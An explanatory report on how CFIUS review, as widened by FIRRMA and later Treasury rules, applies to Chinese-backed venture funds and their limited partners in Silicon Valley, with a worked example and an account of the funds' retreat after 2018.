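# CFIUS scrutiny of Chinese-backed venture capital funds in Silicon Valley

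## What is CFIUS, and why did Chinese venture money draw its attention?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a US interagency committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. For most of its history, it dealt with takeovers and other deals that put a US company under foreign control. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of August 2018 let it review some investments that don't give the investor control. This brought in venture capital, the small, early stakes in young companies that fund much of Silicon Valley's new technology. Concern about China led to the law, though it applies to investors from many countries. By 2018, Chinese investors, some private and some owned by cities or state companies, had bought stakes in hundreds of American startups.

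President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when Washington feared that oil-exporting states would buy up American assets. In 1988, Congress responded to the Japanese firm Fujitsu's attempt to buy the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor by giving the president power to block foreign acquisitions on national security grounds. A 2007 law established the committee in statute. The Treasury chairs it. *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, lists eight other voting members: the departments of State, Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Energy, the US Trade Representative, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

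CFIUS can clear a deal outright or on conditions set out in a mitigation agreement, which may, for example, keep the foreign owner out of a sensitive operation. If no conditions would be enough, the committee refers the case to the president, who alone can prohibit a deal or order the parties to undo one that has closed. Presidents had blocked only three deals by the summer of 2017, according to a law firm's note to clients, *Trump Administration Signals Hard Stance on Chinese Investment in Technology* (Davis, Gorton and Wang, 2017). Other parties gave up before their case reached the White House. The committee does not announce which deals it is examining or what it concludes, so the public record on any one investor tends to be thin.

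### How a venture fund works

A venture fund's manager, the general partner, chooses and oversees its investments. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as pension plans, university endowments, wealthy families and companies. Kupor (2018), then managing partner of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and chair of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's lobbying group, described this arrangement to the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of Scott Kupor*. Under the usual partnership contract, limited partners have no say in investment decisions. They get quarterly financial reports and an annual meeting, but the general partner decides what they learn about the startups. Some also sit on a small advisory committee, which the general partner typically consults about conflicts of interest.

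In an example of Kupor's, a startup sells 20 percent of itself for $50 million, and a foreign investor who takes a quarter of that round ends up with 5 percent, too little to control the company. But a small stake can carry disproportionate rights. The lead investor in a round negotiates the terms, often puts in about half the money, and often takes a board seat. Directors learn about products and plans long before the public does. Board observers learn much the same but can't vote, and an investor with neither position can still negotiate a contractual right to information.

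Chinese investors could have very different degrees of involvement in a startup. A Chinese company might be one of dozens of limited partners in an American fund, or the general partner might itself be Chinese, in which case its own people picked the startups and sat on their boards.

### The gap before 2018

Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could review a deal only if it gave a foreign investor control of a U.S. business, and filing was voluntary. Davis and colleagues reminded clients that there was no penalty for not filing, although the committee could still open a review on its own and a president could unwind the deal. Funds did not have to disclose whose money they managed, and Kupor told senators that tracking the exact sources of venture capital was "nearly impossible".

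In November 2016, Canyon Bridge Capital Partners announced an agreement to buy Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon chipmaker, for $1.3 billion. Canyon Bridge was a new fund with headquarters in Palo Alto, and its first money came from limited partners in China. Davis and colleagues call it a Chinese government-backed fund. Brown and Singh class it among vehicles that exist solely to buy one company and obscure where the capital comes from. CFIUS had jurisdiction because Canyon Bridge wanted to buy the whole company, and it signalled that it would recommend a refusal despite the fund's California headquarters and American managers. President Trump prohibited the purchase on September 13, 2017.

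Danhua Capital, a venture firm beside Stanford University backed by a state enterprise of the Beijing municipal government, held a minority stake in the drone company Flirtey. It had also invested in Cohesity, a data company whose customers included the US Air Force. In a 2018 Reuters article carried by The Quint, Flirtey's spokeswoman said that Danhua had no board seat or information rights. She also said that Flirtey would not knowingly accept Chinese government money, since it dealt with "Delaware-registered, Silicon Valley-based venture capital firms". Danhua looked like such a firm to founders, despite its state backing.

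No fixed ownership percentage defined control, and Davis and colleagues warned that 10 percent could be enough. Soon after the Lattice order, the mapping company Here Technologies abandoned the sale of a 10 percent stake to a group that included China's Tencent and NavInfo. It had spent months trying to satisfy the committee. But an ordinary venture stake of a few percent normally fell outside the committee's jurisdiction, even if the investor could see the company's technology.

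### The case for closing it

The most influential argument for a wider law came from a study by the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon had set up to work with commercial technology companies. Michael Brown, who had run the security software firm Symantec, and Pavneet Singh, who had handled economic relations with China at the National Security Council, wrote the study. It circulated inside the government from early 2017 and became public in March 2018, according to *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018), an analysis by MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy. Senator John Cornyn, who sponsored FIRRMA, cited the study as an inspiration for the bill.

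Brown and Singh searched CB Insights, a commercial database of startup financings, for every US round from January 2010 to October 2017 with an investor from mainland China or Hong Kong. They found 537 such investors, from individuals to banks, and 1,201 financings, of which 81 were in artificial intelligence. These rounds totaled about $31 billion, or 8 percent of all the money raised. In 2015, the peak year, they totaled $11.5 billion, or 16 percent.

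These figures count the whole of each round, including American investors' money, so they overstate Chinese investment. Kupor pointed out that such databases record a $50 million round with $10 million of Chinese money as $50 million. Brown and Singh themselves put actual Chinese investment in early-stage deals in 2015 at $3–4 billion. Data from the research firm Rhodium Group, reproduced in Caixin Global's *Venture Capital, Faraday Cited in Renewed U.S. Allegations* (2018), show about $2.4 billion for that year. The study's summary also describes the 10 to 16 percent as a share of "all venture deals", but the chart behind it shows shares of value. By number of deals, Kupor's figures from another database, PitchBook, come to about 3 percent in each of those years.

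Brown and Singh also argued that the military and civilian uses of AI, robotics and virtual reality are hard to separate, and that later inventions will build on these technologies. Export controls mostly list products, and an early-stage startup may not have a product yet. An early investor learns about the technology as soon as the startup's American backers do, and no US agency was tracking who those investors were.

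The study's examples of Chinese venture firms were WestSummit Capital, Westlake Ventures, GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, ZGC Capital, Hax and Sinovation. Two plainly belonged to the Chinese state, since the Hangzhou city government owned Westlake and 17 state-owned enterprises indirectly owned ZGC. Several of the seven dispute the label, according to the trade journal AVCJ. Hax, a Shenzhen program that helps hardware startups build prototypes, has the clearest reason to object. Its parent, SOSV, considers itself American, has its headquarters outside China and raises no money from Chinese limited partners. European entrepreneurs founded Hax, according to MacroPolo.

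The mistake affects the figures. Brown and Singh credit Hax with 14 of 29 deals involving Chinese investors between 2014 and 2016, "nearly half" of the total. But their own charts show 731 such deals in those years, only 29 of them in robotics. The claim therefore holds at most for robotics, and if Hax was not Chinese, many of the robotics deals they counted may not have involved Chinese investors.

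In June 2018, Reuters reported that more than 20 Silicon Valley venture firms had close ties to a Chinese government fund or state-owned company. It based the count on interviews and public information, and TRT World's *Chinese investment in Silicon Valley creates risks for startups* (2018) gives the same figure. The ties ranged from ownership to partial funding. Oriza Ventures belonged to the investment arm of the Suzhou city government and SAIC Capital to a state carmaker, while 500 Startups, a well-known American accelerator, had raised only part of its main fund from the Hangzhou government. Amino Capital in Palo Alto had taken money from Westlake, which had invested in at least nine other local funds. Amino's founder, Larry Li, said that a new manager in 2012 had no hope of getting money from the Harvard or Yale endowments and took what was available.

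The US Trade Representative, whose office conducts American trade policy, published a report on Chinese acquisition of US technology in the spring of 2018. An update that November, quoted by IP-Watch (2018), found that Chinese investment abroad was increasingly going into venture capital in centers such as Silicon Valley, at record levels. According to Caixin Global, the firms it singled out as state-backed were 6 Dimensions Capital in healthcare, Oriza, and Digital Horizon Capital, formerly Danhua. Congress had passed FIRRMA three months before the update, so the update can explain only why the pressure continued.

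### The reply

MacroPolo accepted much of the Pentagon study, including its account of Beijing's industrial policy and of dual-use technology. What it found missing was the link between those and venture investing. The Chinese government wants American technology, and Chinese funds buy into American startups; it does not follow that the funds are buying on the government's behalf. "Inference is hardly proof," as the analysis puts it. As evidence of "government sponsorship" at Sinovation, a private firm with headquarters in Beijing, Brown and Singh offered awards from a ministry and the city. MacroPolo replied that Chinese authorities hand out such titles freely, and that most limited partners in Sinovation's US funds were American organizations. (Its author disclosed having worked with Sinovation's founder, Kai-Fu Lee.)

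Brown and Singh describe one startup that had trouble with a Chinese investor. Alibaba was both a large investor in Quixey, a Silicon Valley search company, and a major customer. By their account, Alibaba refused to pay Quixey for custom work, then used the resulting cash shortage to win better financing terms. This was an aggressive use of a minority stake, but Alibaba was a private internet company, and nothing in the story involves a venture fund or an instruction from Beijing.

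MacroPolo also reported, citing sources in Silicon Valley, that state-backed funds were among the least active Chinese investors because they lacked the record and contacts needed to get into good deals. Danhua's stake in Cohesity is at least one exception. MacroPolo was more persuasive about the harm restrictions could do to startups. American startups could replace the cash fairly easily, but they would find it harder to replace an investor who could give them access to Shenzhen's factories, and a rule against anything with a Chinese connection would cut off both. Even so, MacroPolo thought some new restrictions were warranted.

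Kupor's narrower, more practical concern was that the draft bill defined its exemption for "passive" investment so tightly that a US fund might have to file merely because it had foreign limited partners. A fund lasts about a decade, and when it raises money, nobody knows whether it will later back a company with sensitive technology. Clearance could take four months, while investors often decide on a round within weeks or days. Kupor asked Congress to state that foreign limited partners do not make a US venture fund a "foreign person", the legal term for an investor whose deals CFIUS may review. He also wanted an exemption for very small direct stakes.

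He offered two reassurances about limited partners. First, he guessed that Chinese investors supplied under 5 percent of the money that limited partners commit to US venture funds, and believed that most of the Chinese money came from families and consumer internet companies, with little from the state. But he was an interested party, and the secrecy he described made his estimate impossible to check. Second, he said that contracts keep technical secrets from limited partners. That is convincing for a large fund with many backers. In small funds, however, Reuters' sources said a Chinese government fund might supply much of the money and so be able to ask about the startups or help them open offices in China.

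### What Congress passed

Senators Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein and two House sponsors had introduced FIRRMA in November 2017. President Trump backed it instead of investment restrictions aimed at China alone, and said he would use his executive powers if Congress did not act quickly. The final text, which NVCA's *Foreign Investment Bill and its Impact on the VC and Startup Ecosystem* describes, gave each side much of what it wanted.

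CFIUS gained the power to review a stake of any size in a company with critical technology if the stake gives the foreign investor access to private technical information, a board or observer seat, or a role in the company's substantive decisions. In return, Congress dropped wording that would have allowed review whenever an investor could see any nonpublic business information, so a limited partner's access to quarterly accounts does not count. Congress also tied "critical technology" mostly to the export control lists, which stopped the committee from adding categories as it saw fit. The Senate had wanted the law to cover every country without exemption, while the House had wanted it to cover only a short list that included China and Russia. The final bill instead told CFIUS to write criteria for which foreign investors the new powers would cover.

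A special clarification for funds lets a foreign limited partner sit on an advisory committee without bringing the fund's investments under review, provided that the limited partner cannot control the fund and the general partner is not a foreign person. This gave American managers with some Chinese money most of what Kupor had asked for. It did not help funds with a Chinese general partner, however small the stakes they bought.

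## How do the rules reach a minority investor or a limited partner?

Most of the Treasury's detailed regulations implementing FIRRMA took effect on February 13, 2020. CFIUS may review a minority stake if the investor is a foreign person, the startup is a "TID US business" (for technology, infrastructure and data), and the stake gives the investor certain kinds of access or influence. The regulations call such a stake a covered investment. Commenters asked for a minimum size, but the Treasury declined to set one, according to the notes to the final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). The parties must notify CFIUS of some covered investments before closing, but others need no filing.

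### When a fund counts as foreign

A foreign person is a foreign national, a foreign government, a foreign entity, or any entity that one of these controls. A partnership formed in Delaware can't be a "foreign entity", since that term covers only organizations formed under another country's law, but it can still be a foreign person because of who controls it. In one of the official examples, which FindLaw reproduces, a US company counts as a foreign person because its parent is foreign. Delaware registration, which had reassured the drone company Flirtey, therefore doesn't establish that a partnership isn't a foreign person.

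Registering abroad doesn't by itself make a fund a foreign entity. According to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, a fund registered in the Cayman Islands but run from New York by American citizens is probably not a foreign entity, because a fund's principal place of business is wherever its general partner directs it.

The general partner normally controls a fund, even if it put in little of the money. In an example from the eCFR, an online version of the federal regulations, two limited partners each hold 49 percent of a partnership and the general partner holds 2 percent. The general partner makes all the important decisions, so it alone controls the fund. If the limited partners can veto major investments and choose who represents the fund on startups' boards, they control it too. If a Chinese citizen controls the general partner, both the general partner and the fund are foreign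 persons.

That holds even if the Chinese citizen is a permanent resident of the United States. According to an unofficial copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, a foreign national is anyone who isn't a US national, and a US national is a citizen or someone else who owes the country permanent allegiance. There is no exception for permanent residents, so a manager with a green card can make a California fund foreign, however long they have lived in the US.

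A foreign limited partner can also make an American-run fund foreign if it has enough leverage over the general partner. For example, if the partnership contract requires 90 percent of the limited partners' votes to remove the general partner, a foreign limited partner with 13 percent can block the removal. Cleary Trade Watch warns that CFIUS could treat this as control. A clause denying all limited partners control would not prevent that. Foreign money alone is not enough to make a fund foreign. Ten unconnected foreign investors with 6 percent each would supply most of a fund's capital without doing so. CFIUS would probably add their votes together if they belonged to the same government or had agreed to act together.

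At Congress's request, CFIUS wrote criteria that exempt qualifying investors who come from a few close allies, at first Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Chinese investors are not exempt.

### When an AI startup is a TID US business

Buchalter's *CFIUS 101 for VC Sponsors* (2026), a law firm's guide for fund managers, states flatly that "An AI startup is technology." The regulations are narrower. A company qualifies on technology grounds only if it produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops a "critical technology". That term covers:

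- military items on the US Munitions List
- items that the Commerce Control List restricts under international agreements, or for regional stability or surreptitious listening
- certain nuclear technology
- certain dangerous pathogens and toxins
- "emerging and foundational technologies" that the Commerce Department controls under a 2018 export law

AI is not its own category of critical technology, so a startup that builds a customer service chatbot doesn't develop a critical technology merely because it trains a neural network. If the Commerce Department adds a particular kind of AI software to the relevant control list, companies developing it automatically fall within the definition.

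Chip design is different because, since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required a license to send the most powerful AI chips, or the technology for making them, to China. Regional stability is one of the reasons for the control, which makes these chips critical technologies under the CFIUS rules. Commerce has since revised the performance thresholds, and a startup designing a weaker chip may fall outside them. A software company that buys powerful chips to run its models doesn't design or produce them. In a similar example in the regulations, a manufacturer that fits a controlled component into an uncontrolled product does not become a TID US business by doing so.

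AI software companies can still qualify as TID US businesses in other ways. Some encryption software is on the control list, so a product's security features may count. Others qualify because of personal data. A company that holds identifiable medical records on more than a million people, including Americans, qualifies whatever its software does, and so does one with a demonstrated plan to collect that much data as part of its main product. The million-person threshold doesn't apply to a company that tailors its products to national security agencies or their staff. Companies that perform specified functions for listed critical infrastructure also qualify.

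### What the investor must receive

Even in a TID US business, a foreign minority stake is a covered investment only if it gives the investor one of the rights that FIRRMA lists: access to material nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat, the right to nominate a director, or involvement in substantive decisions about critical technology, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure. Merely voting shares doesn't count as involvement.

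For a chip startup, "material nonpublic technical information" means nonpublic knowledge needed to design, develop, test or make the chip. Financial results don't count, and neither does a notice that the company has finished a prototype, if it contains no technical details. A right to see the information counts as access even if the investor never uses it.

An investor can have "involvement" without a veto, since a right to be consulted or to advise the person who decides is enough. Substantive decisions can include those about research budgets, corporate strategy and choice of suppliers. Venture investors often promise founders help with such decisions, so a foreign fund could make a covered investment without taking a board seat. CFIUS may also review a later change in an investor's rights, such as when a startup gives a passive foreign shareholder a board seat.

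### Section 800.307: the advisory committee

Section 800.307 of the regulations, which the eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* sets out, gives the exact terms of the clarification that Congress had granted to funds. A foreign limited partner's seat on a fund's committee doesn't create a covered investment if six conditions hold:

1. A general partner, or an equivalent manager, has exclusive management of the fund.
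2. That manager is not a foreign person.
3. The committee can't approve, block or otherwise control the fund's investments, or the manager's decisions about companies in which the fund has invested.
4. The foreign limited partner has no other means of controlling the fund. It can't control those same decisions, and it can't on its own dismiss the manager, prevent the manager's dismissal, select the manager or set the manager's pay.
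5. The limited partner gets no material nonpublic technical information through the committee.
6. The investment gives the limited partner none of the access, rights or involvement that would make it a covered investment.

A committee's vote to waive a conflict of interest doesn't ordinarily count as control. CFIUS kept the power to decide otherwise in "extraordinary circumstances".

The sixth condition makes this a modest concession. A limited partner's investment is covered if the partner receives a chip's design files, with or without a committee seat. Section 800.307 only ensures that the seat doesn't by itself make the investment covered. But the Treasury wrote in 2020 that failing a condition creates no presumption that an investment is covered, and that CFIUS would have to look at the facts.

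### When the parties must file

On November 10, 2018, CFIUS began a pilot program that made filing mandatory, for the first time, for some foreign investments in critical technology, including minority stakes. According to the Treasury Department's *FAQs on FIRRMA Critical Technology Pilot Program* (2018), the program covered an investment only if the American company used its critical technology in one of the industries on a published list or designed it specifically for one of them. The parties had to file 45 days before closing. The program applied to investors from every country.

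The February 2020 regulations kept the industry test, cut the notice period to 30 days and added a test for foreign government stakes. Lawyers had complained that startups were hard to match to industry codes. In September, the Treasury Department (2020) published a second rule that replaced the list of industries with a test based on export licenses. The new test applied from October 15, 2020, except to deals signed before then.

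The parties now check whether US law would require a license to export the startup's critical technology to the investor. The answer depends on the investor's country, so a technology that needs a license for China but not for Britain can trigger a filing for a Chinese investor but not for a British one. The rule therefore particularly affects Chinese investors, though it doesn't name China. But a Chinese investor no longer has to file just because a startup is in a sensitive industry, if the startup's technology needs no license for China.

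A fund's relevant country is the one from which its general partner runs it. The parties must also consider anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the general partner. A fund with an office in Palo Alto may therefore have to file because a Chinese citizen in Shanghai owns a quarter of its general partner. Limited partners' shares of the fund don't count toward the 25 percent.

The mandatory filing test is more lenient toward permanent residents than CFIUS's definition of a foreign person. The test follows export law in treating an individual's nationality, and the Commerce Department's export rules don't class a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person. On that reading, a Chinese citizen with a green card who controls a California fund exposes its investments to CFIUS review, but his citizenship alone wouldn't make filing mandatory for investments involving technology that Commerce controls.

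The test for foreign government stakes does not depend on an export license. The eCFR's *Substantial interest* requires both that the foreign investor acquire at least 25 percent of the voting interest in the TID US business and that the national and local governments of one foreign country together hold at least 49 percent of the investor. In a fund run by a general partner, only the government's share of the general partner counts toward the 49 percent. A Chinese city could therefore supply nine-tenths of a fund's money without meeting the test. The 25 percent threshold also excludes most ordinary venture stakes, so the rule does little about the state-backed limited partners who had worried the Pentagon.

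A fund is exempt from both tests if its general partner manages it exclusively and isn't a foreign person, and if no foreign limited partner on its advisory committee has control. The eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* gives the example of a foreign fund that meets these conditions and acquires 10 percent of a critical technology company and a board seat. That is a covered investment, so CFIUS may review it, but the fund doesn't have to file. There is also an exemption for technology that qualifies for certain export license exceptions, which applies to many companies whose only critical technology is routine encryption. Companies that are TID US businesses solely because of their data or infrastructure face only the government-stake test.

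Export controls can change while a deal is under way. The parties apply the control lists as they stood on the earliest of several dates, usually the day they signed a binding agreement. If Commerce lists the startup's product between signing and closing, the parties don't have to file with CFIUS, although it may still be able to review the deal.

A mandatory filing can be a declaration, a short form that CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. Both the startup and the investor are responsible for filing. In 2023, the law firm Covington put the maximum penalty for failing to file at $250,000 or the value of the deal. A Treasury rule that took effect on December 26, 2024 raised the maximum to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so a missed filing on a $3 million seed investment could bring a $5 million penalty.

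### The guidance of May 2023

On May 11, 2023, the Treasury Department said on the CFIUS website that the committee may ask about every foreign investor in a fund during a review, including limited partners. It may ask where each investor is organized and who ultimately owns it, even if the fund has promised to keep that information secret. The committee must itself keep the information confidential.

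Before the guidance, CFIUS had demanded full lists of limited partners in some cases, largely involving funds from China, according to Covington. Well-known managers from allied countries could usually provide a summary, or leave out investors with less than 5 percent of the American company. After the guidance, they could no longer count on being allowed to do either. A fund has three business days to answer the committee's questions during the review of a notice, and two for a declaration, so Covington advised managers to warn their limited partners before filing. The guidance doesn't require funds to disclose their investors when there is no case before the committee.

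The Treasury's other answer concerned deals made in stages. Startups often need money quickly, so some foreign investors had bought shares without special rights right away and waited for CFIUS clearance before taking a board seat. The Treasury said that the parties to such a deal must file at least 30 days before the first transfer of any shares. If an investor takes 25 percent on July 1 but gains the right to control the company only after the review, the parties must file by June 1.

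Covington objected that the guidance contradicted the Treasury's own 2020 notes, which tied the deadline to the first transfer or change in rights "that constitutes a covered transaction", and a purely passive purchase isn't one. The firm also asked what would happen if the second stage never took place, since the parties would have had to file over a board seat that the investor never received. The objection is strong as a reading of the regulations, but a startup that relies on it risks a penalty. The guidance doesn't cover instruments that convert into shares later, such as convertible notes, which have their own timing rule.

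### A worked example

Suppose a $100 million Delaware fund run from Palo Alto buys 8 percent of an AI chip startup. A company owned by the city of Beijing has put $40 million into the fund but owns no part of the general partner. If the company's share of the profits matches its share of the money, it has an indirect interest of 3.2 percent in the startup. On the day of signing, exporting the chip's technology to China would require a license. In every case but the last, American citizens control the general partner.

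| Arrangement | May CFIUS review the investment? | Is filing mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing company is a passive limited partner | No | No |
| It has an advisory committee seat only | No, if all six conditions hold | No |
| It receives the startup's technical reports | Yes | Probably, though the rule's text is unclear |
| A Chinese national controls the general partner, and the fund has an observer seat at the startup | Yes | Yes, if that person owns at least 25 percent of the general partner and isn't a US permanent resident |

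The government-stake test makes no difference in any of these cases, because 8 percent is far below 25 percent.

A limited partner with 40 percent of the money is passive only if the fund's contract keeps it passive. If removing the general partner takes two-thirds of the limited partners' votes, the other limited partners can't do it without the Beijing company. CFIUS could then treat the fund as foreign, and could review its stake in the startup if the fund had, for example, a board seat there. This blocking vote would also fail the fourth condition of section 800.307, so the advisory seat would lose its protection. The answers in the first two rows assume that the Beijing company has no blocking vote.

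Much depends on what the technical reports contain. Sales figures and a note that the prototype works would leave the Beijing company in the same position as a passive investor. Circuit designs would make the company's indirect stake a covered investment, even though the fund is American. Sending the designs to Beijing would also be an export that needs a license.

Whether the Beijing company must file is harder to say. In an official example very close to this case, a foreign limited partner that receives technical information through an exempt fund must file. But the export-license test applies to a person "directly acquiring" a covered investment, or to someone who holds at least 25 percent of that person. The Beijing company invests indirectly and owns none of the general partner. The example also dates from early 2020, when the industry test was still in force, and the regulations provide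 that examples don't alter the meaning of the text. However, the Treasury kept the example when it changed the test, and wrote that the new wording covers both direct and indirect interests. The Treasury evidently meant such a limited partner to file, and because the maximum penalty is at least $5 million, filing is the sensible course.

In the last case, the fund is a foreign person because of its manager, and the observer seat makes the stake a covered investment. Running the fund from Palo Alto doesn't avoid a filing if the manager owns a quarter or more of the general partner, because the export test then depends on the manager's nationality. If the manager is a permanent resident, CFIUS may still review the deal, but filing is probably no longer mandatory. Under the 2023 guidance, delaying the observer seat until after the review wouldn't delay a mandatory filing. The Beijing company's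 $40 million doesn't affect any of these answers. But once a case is open, CFIUS can ask who the limited partners are and consider the state money when judging the risk.

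## What happened to the Chinese-backed funds after 2018?

Chinese venture investment in American startups peaked in 2018, the year Congress passed FIRRMA, and fell by about half in 2019. Several of the best-known Chinese-backed firms in Silicon Valley cut back around the same time, though there is no public CFIUS order against any of them.

### The money

Rhodium Group's estimates are the usual source for the size of the fall, but its figure for 2018 has changed a great deal. *Chinese investors flee Silicon Valley* (Dawn, January 2019), a Reuters article, gives $3 billion. Rhodium Group raised the estimate to $3.6 billion that May (2019) and to $4.7 billion a year later (2020). The South China Morning Post's *The party's over for Chinese venture capitalists in Silicon Valley*, which uses Rhodium's data, gives $4.59 billion for 2018 and $2.27 billion for 2019.

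Rhodium keeps updating its database, even for past years, and news of funding rounds often comes in late. When it knows only the total size of a round, it divides the money equally among the known investors, so one Chinese investor among five in a $50 million round is counted as contributing $10 million. A round of unknown size counts as zero. If the size becomes public a year later, the total for the earlier year goes up.

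| Period of investment | Rhodium's estimate | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3 billion | January 2019 |
| 2018 | $3.6 billion | May 2019 |
| 2018 | $4.7 billion | May 2020 |
| 2019 | $2.6 billion | May 2020 |
| 2019 | $2.3 billion | May 2021 |
| First half of 2020 | $800 million | September 2020 |
| All of 2020 | $3.2 billion | May 2021 |

The $800 million figure comes from the US-China Investment Project's *Two-Way Street* (2020), which uses Rhodium's data and calls it the lowest level since 2014. But several large rounds later brought the year's total above 2019's. Rhodium Group (2021) counted 249 rounds with Chinese investors in 2020. More than half were in health and biotechnology, and only 26 were in information and communications technology. The largest of the 26 was for Ambiq Micro, a Texas chip company, so some Chinese money was still going into semiconductors.

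Rhodium counts a fund as Chinese if its general partner is Chinese-owned, so its totals leave out Chinese limited partners in American funds. The totals do include direct investments by companies such as Tencent. State-owned investors took part in only 11 percent of the rounds with Chinese participants between 2000 and 2018.

S&P Global (2026) has figures for recent years, but its dollar amounts can't be compared with Rhodium's because they cover private equity as well as venture capital and include Hong Kong. On this measure, investment in the US fell from $26.11 billion in 2021 to $8.89 billion in 2024 and $5.96 billion in 2025 (up to December 23). The number of deals fell from 438 to 271 and then 164.

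### What became of the funds

Danhua Capital's state backer was Zhongguancun Development Group. According to The Quint, Danhua's founder, the Stanford physicist Shoucheng Zhang, told Reuters in 2018 that most of its limited partners were companies listed in New York or Hong Kong. Both can be true, since a fund can have one influential government investor among many private ones. In July 2019, AVCJ reported that the firm, by then renamed Digital Horizon Capital, was struggling to get into American deals.

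Sinovation Ventures had closed its US operation by then, according to AVCJ's industry sources. The firm continued to operate in China, and in November 2023 AVCJ reported that an AI language model business developed by Sinovation had reached a $1 billion valuation.

ZGC Capital was reducing or reconsidering its American activities in mid-2019. ZGC is short for Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. A state-backed group of the same name had opened the ZGC Innovation Center in Santa Clara in May 2016. The center had 75,000 square feet of offices and event space, and the group offered startups money and mentoring there. According to the South China Morning Post, the center's stated mission on its website was to help Zhongguancun capital go abroad and to bring back "overseas advanced technology and talents". The newspaper writes about the center in the past tense but gives no closing date.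 There are few clear accounts of what Danhua, Sinovation and ZGC did in the US after 2019, and it's uncertain what they still owned there by 2026.

Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies had also set up investment teams in Silicon Valley. AVCJ described these teams as "diminished, if not defunct" in 2019. A source close to Alibaba's team said that it had three people in the US and didn't know how they would stay busy. But the parent companies kept investing. Alibaba joined a $750 million round for the video service Quibi in early 2020, and Rhodium's figures for early 2021 include $90 million from Tencent for the social media company Reddit. Both were consumer businesses rather than chip or defense technology companies.

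*The Real Impact of CFIUS on Venture Capital in Silicon Valley* (China-US Focus, 2019) describes three options for Chinese-backed funds that still had money to invest. They could limit themselves to passive stakes, wind up early and return the money, or replace their Chinese general partners with Americans who had real control. Passive stakes were a poor fit for funds meant to help startups enter China, since that usually required a close working relationship. Funds were privately discussing replacing their partners, but the article doesn't name any that had done so.

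### Hone Capital

Hone Capital invested in far more startups than most venture firms do. CSC Group, a Chinese private equity company led by the billionaire Shan Xiangshuang, set it up in California in 2015. According to El Cronista, which carried a Financial Times investigation in Spanish, CSC committed $400 million to a fund that would invest through AngelList, a website for backing very young startups. By 2017, Hone had put $215 million into about 360 companies, or roughly $600,000 each. People familiar with its business said many of these companies gave Hone no confidential information.

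Hone's retreat began with the finances of its owner, CSC. Chinese securities regulators had penalized CSC, and in 2019 the group's finance executives asked Hone's head, Veronica Wu, to sell most of Hone's assets to meet CSC's obligations. CSC eventually offered only 20 percent of the $400 million. Wu and Hone's finance chief left in 2020. Hone has sued them for fraud, which they deny, and they have sued Hone and CSC over pay.

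In September 2024, the Financial Times reported that the FBI was investigating whether Hone had obtained information about startups' technology, finances or clients for its owner or for Beijing. PYMNTS's *FBI Reportedly Investigating Hone Capital's Connections to China* adds that some of the startups had US government contracts and some of Hone's money may have come from the Chinese government. Hone had owned less than 1 percent of one of the startups, Boom, which is developing a supersonic airliner and works with the US Air Force. FBI agents interviewed Boom's executives in 2023, and a person close to the company was confident that no technical or financial information had been passed on.

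Lawyers for CSC and Shan called the allegations "completely baseless" and blamed anti-Chinese sentiment and former executives in litigation with the group. The FBI told PYMNTS that it neither confirms nor denies specific investigations. The published accounts describe suspicions but contain no evidence that Hone gave anyone a trade secret. An FBI inquiry is separate from a CFIUS review, and neither account mentions a CFIUS case against Hone.

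### How CFIUS finds deals that nobody filed

FIRRMA also gave the committee money to look for non-notified transactions, which are deals the parties never filed with it. Edwards (2021), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says that the Treasury's CFIUS staff grew from about 12 people in 2018 to about 70. Some worked with the FBI, using its database of foreign deals and ranking each deal by the threat it might pose.

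According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, dozens of Treasury case officers and analysts at other agencies search deal databases, press releases, bankruptcy filings and social media. They also receive tips. The Treasury published an email address for tips in the summer of 2020, and lawyers warned that companies could use it to make trouble for their rivals.

That spring, dozens of companies had begun to receive letters about old investments, according to ETCentric's *Federal Government Probes Foreign Investments in U.S. Tech* (2020), a summary of a Washington Post article. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer and former CFIUS member, said some inquiries concerned matters almost ten years old. Some China-backed venture funds had curbed their activity, which tech executives attributed partly to the inquiries, according to an extract from the Post article on the website of WITA, a trade association.

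An inquiry usually starts with an email to the American company about a "confidential and time sensitive" matter. Lawyers warn on JD Supra that recipients may mistake it for spam, and that CFIUS may then investigate without them. The committee first asks about the deal and the foreign investor's rights to establish whether it has jurisdiction. That can be very difficult for an old minority stake, because the committee's powers over non-controlling investments only began with the pilot program in November 2018. It also asks who owns the investor, what else the investor has bought, and whether the investor has access to sensitive technology or data.

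The questions can go on for weeks or months. If the answers satisfy CFIUS, it may stop writing, and Cleary Gottlieb suggests that after six months of silence a company can reasonably assume the matter is over. Otherwise, CFIUS asks for a formal filing, and a review of up to 90 days begins. CFIUS can review a deal it has never cleared at any time.

Few CFIUS inquiries into deals that weren't filed lead to a request for a filing. In 2020, the CFIUS team that looks for such deals put 117 before the committee, which requested filings for 17. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 84 inquiries for 2022, 60 for 2023 and 76 for 2024, when CFIUS requested 12 filings. In 2025, the committee identified thousands of possible cases, looked more closely at 90 and opened 62 inquiries, according to MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*. It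 requested nine filings, and the parties to two other deals filed before it asked. Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* also reports 62 inquiries. These counts cover investors from every country and don't show how many of the deals were venture stakes.

### Forced sales

In 2017, the Chinese company iCarbonX bought a majority of PatientsLikeMe, an American online network for people with health conditions. CFIUS made it sell its stake in 2019. The committee didn't need its new powers to do this because iCarbonX had control of the company.

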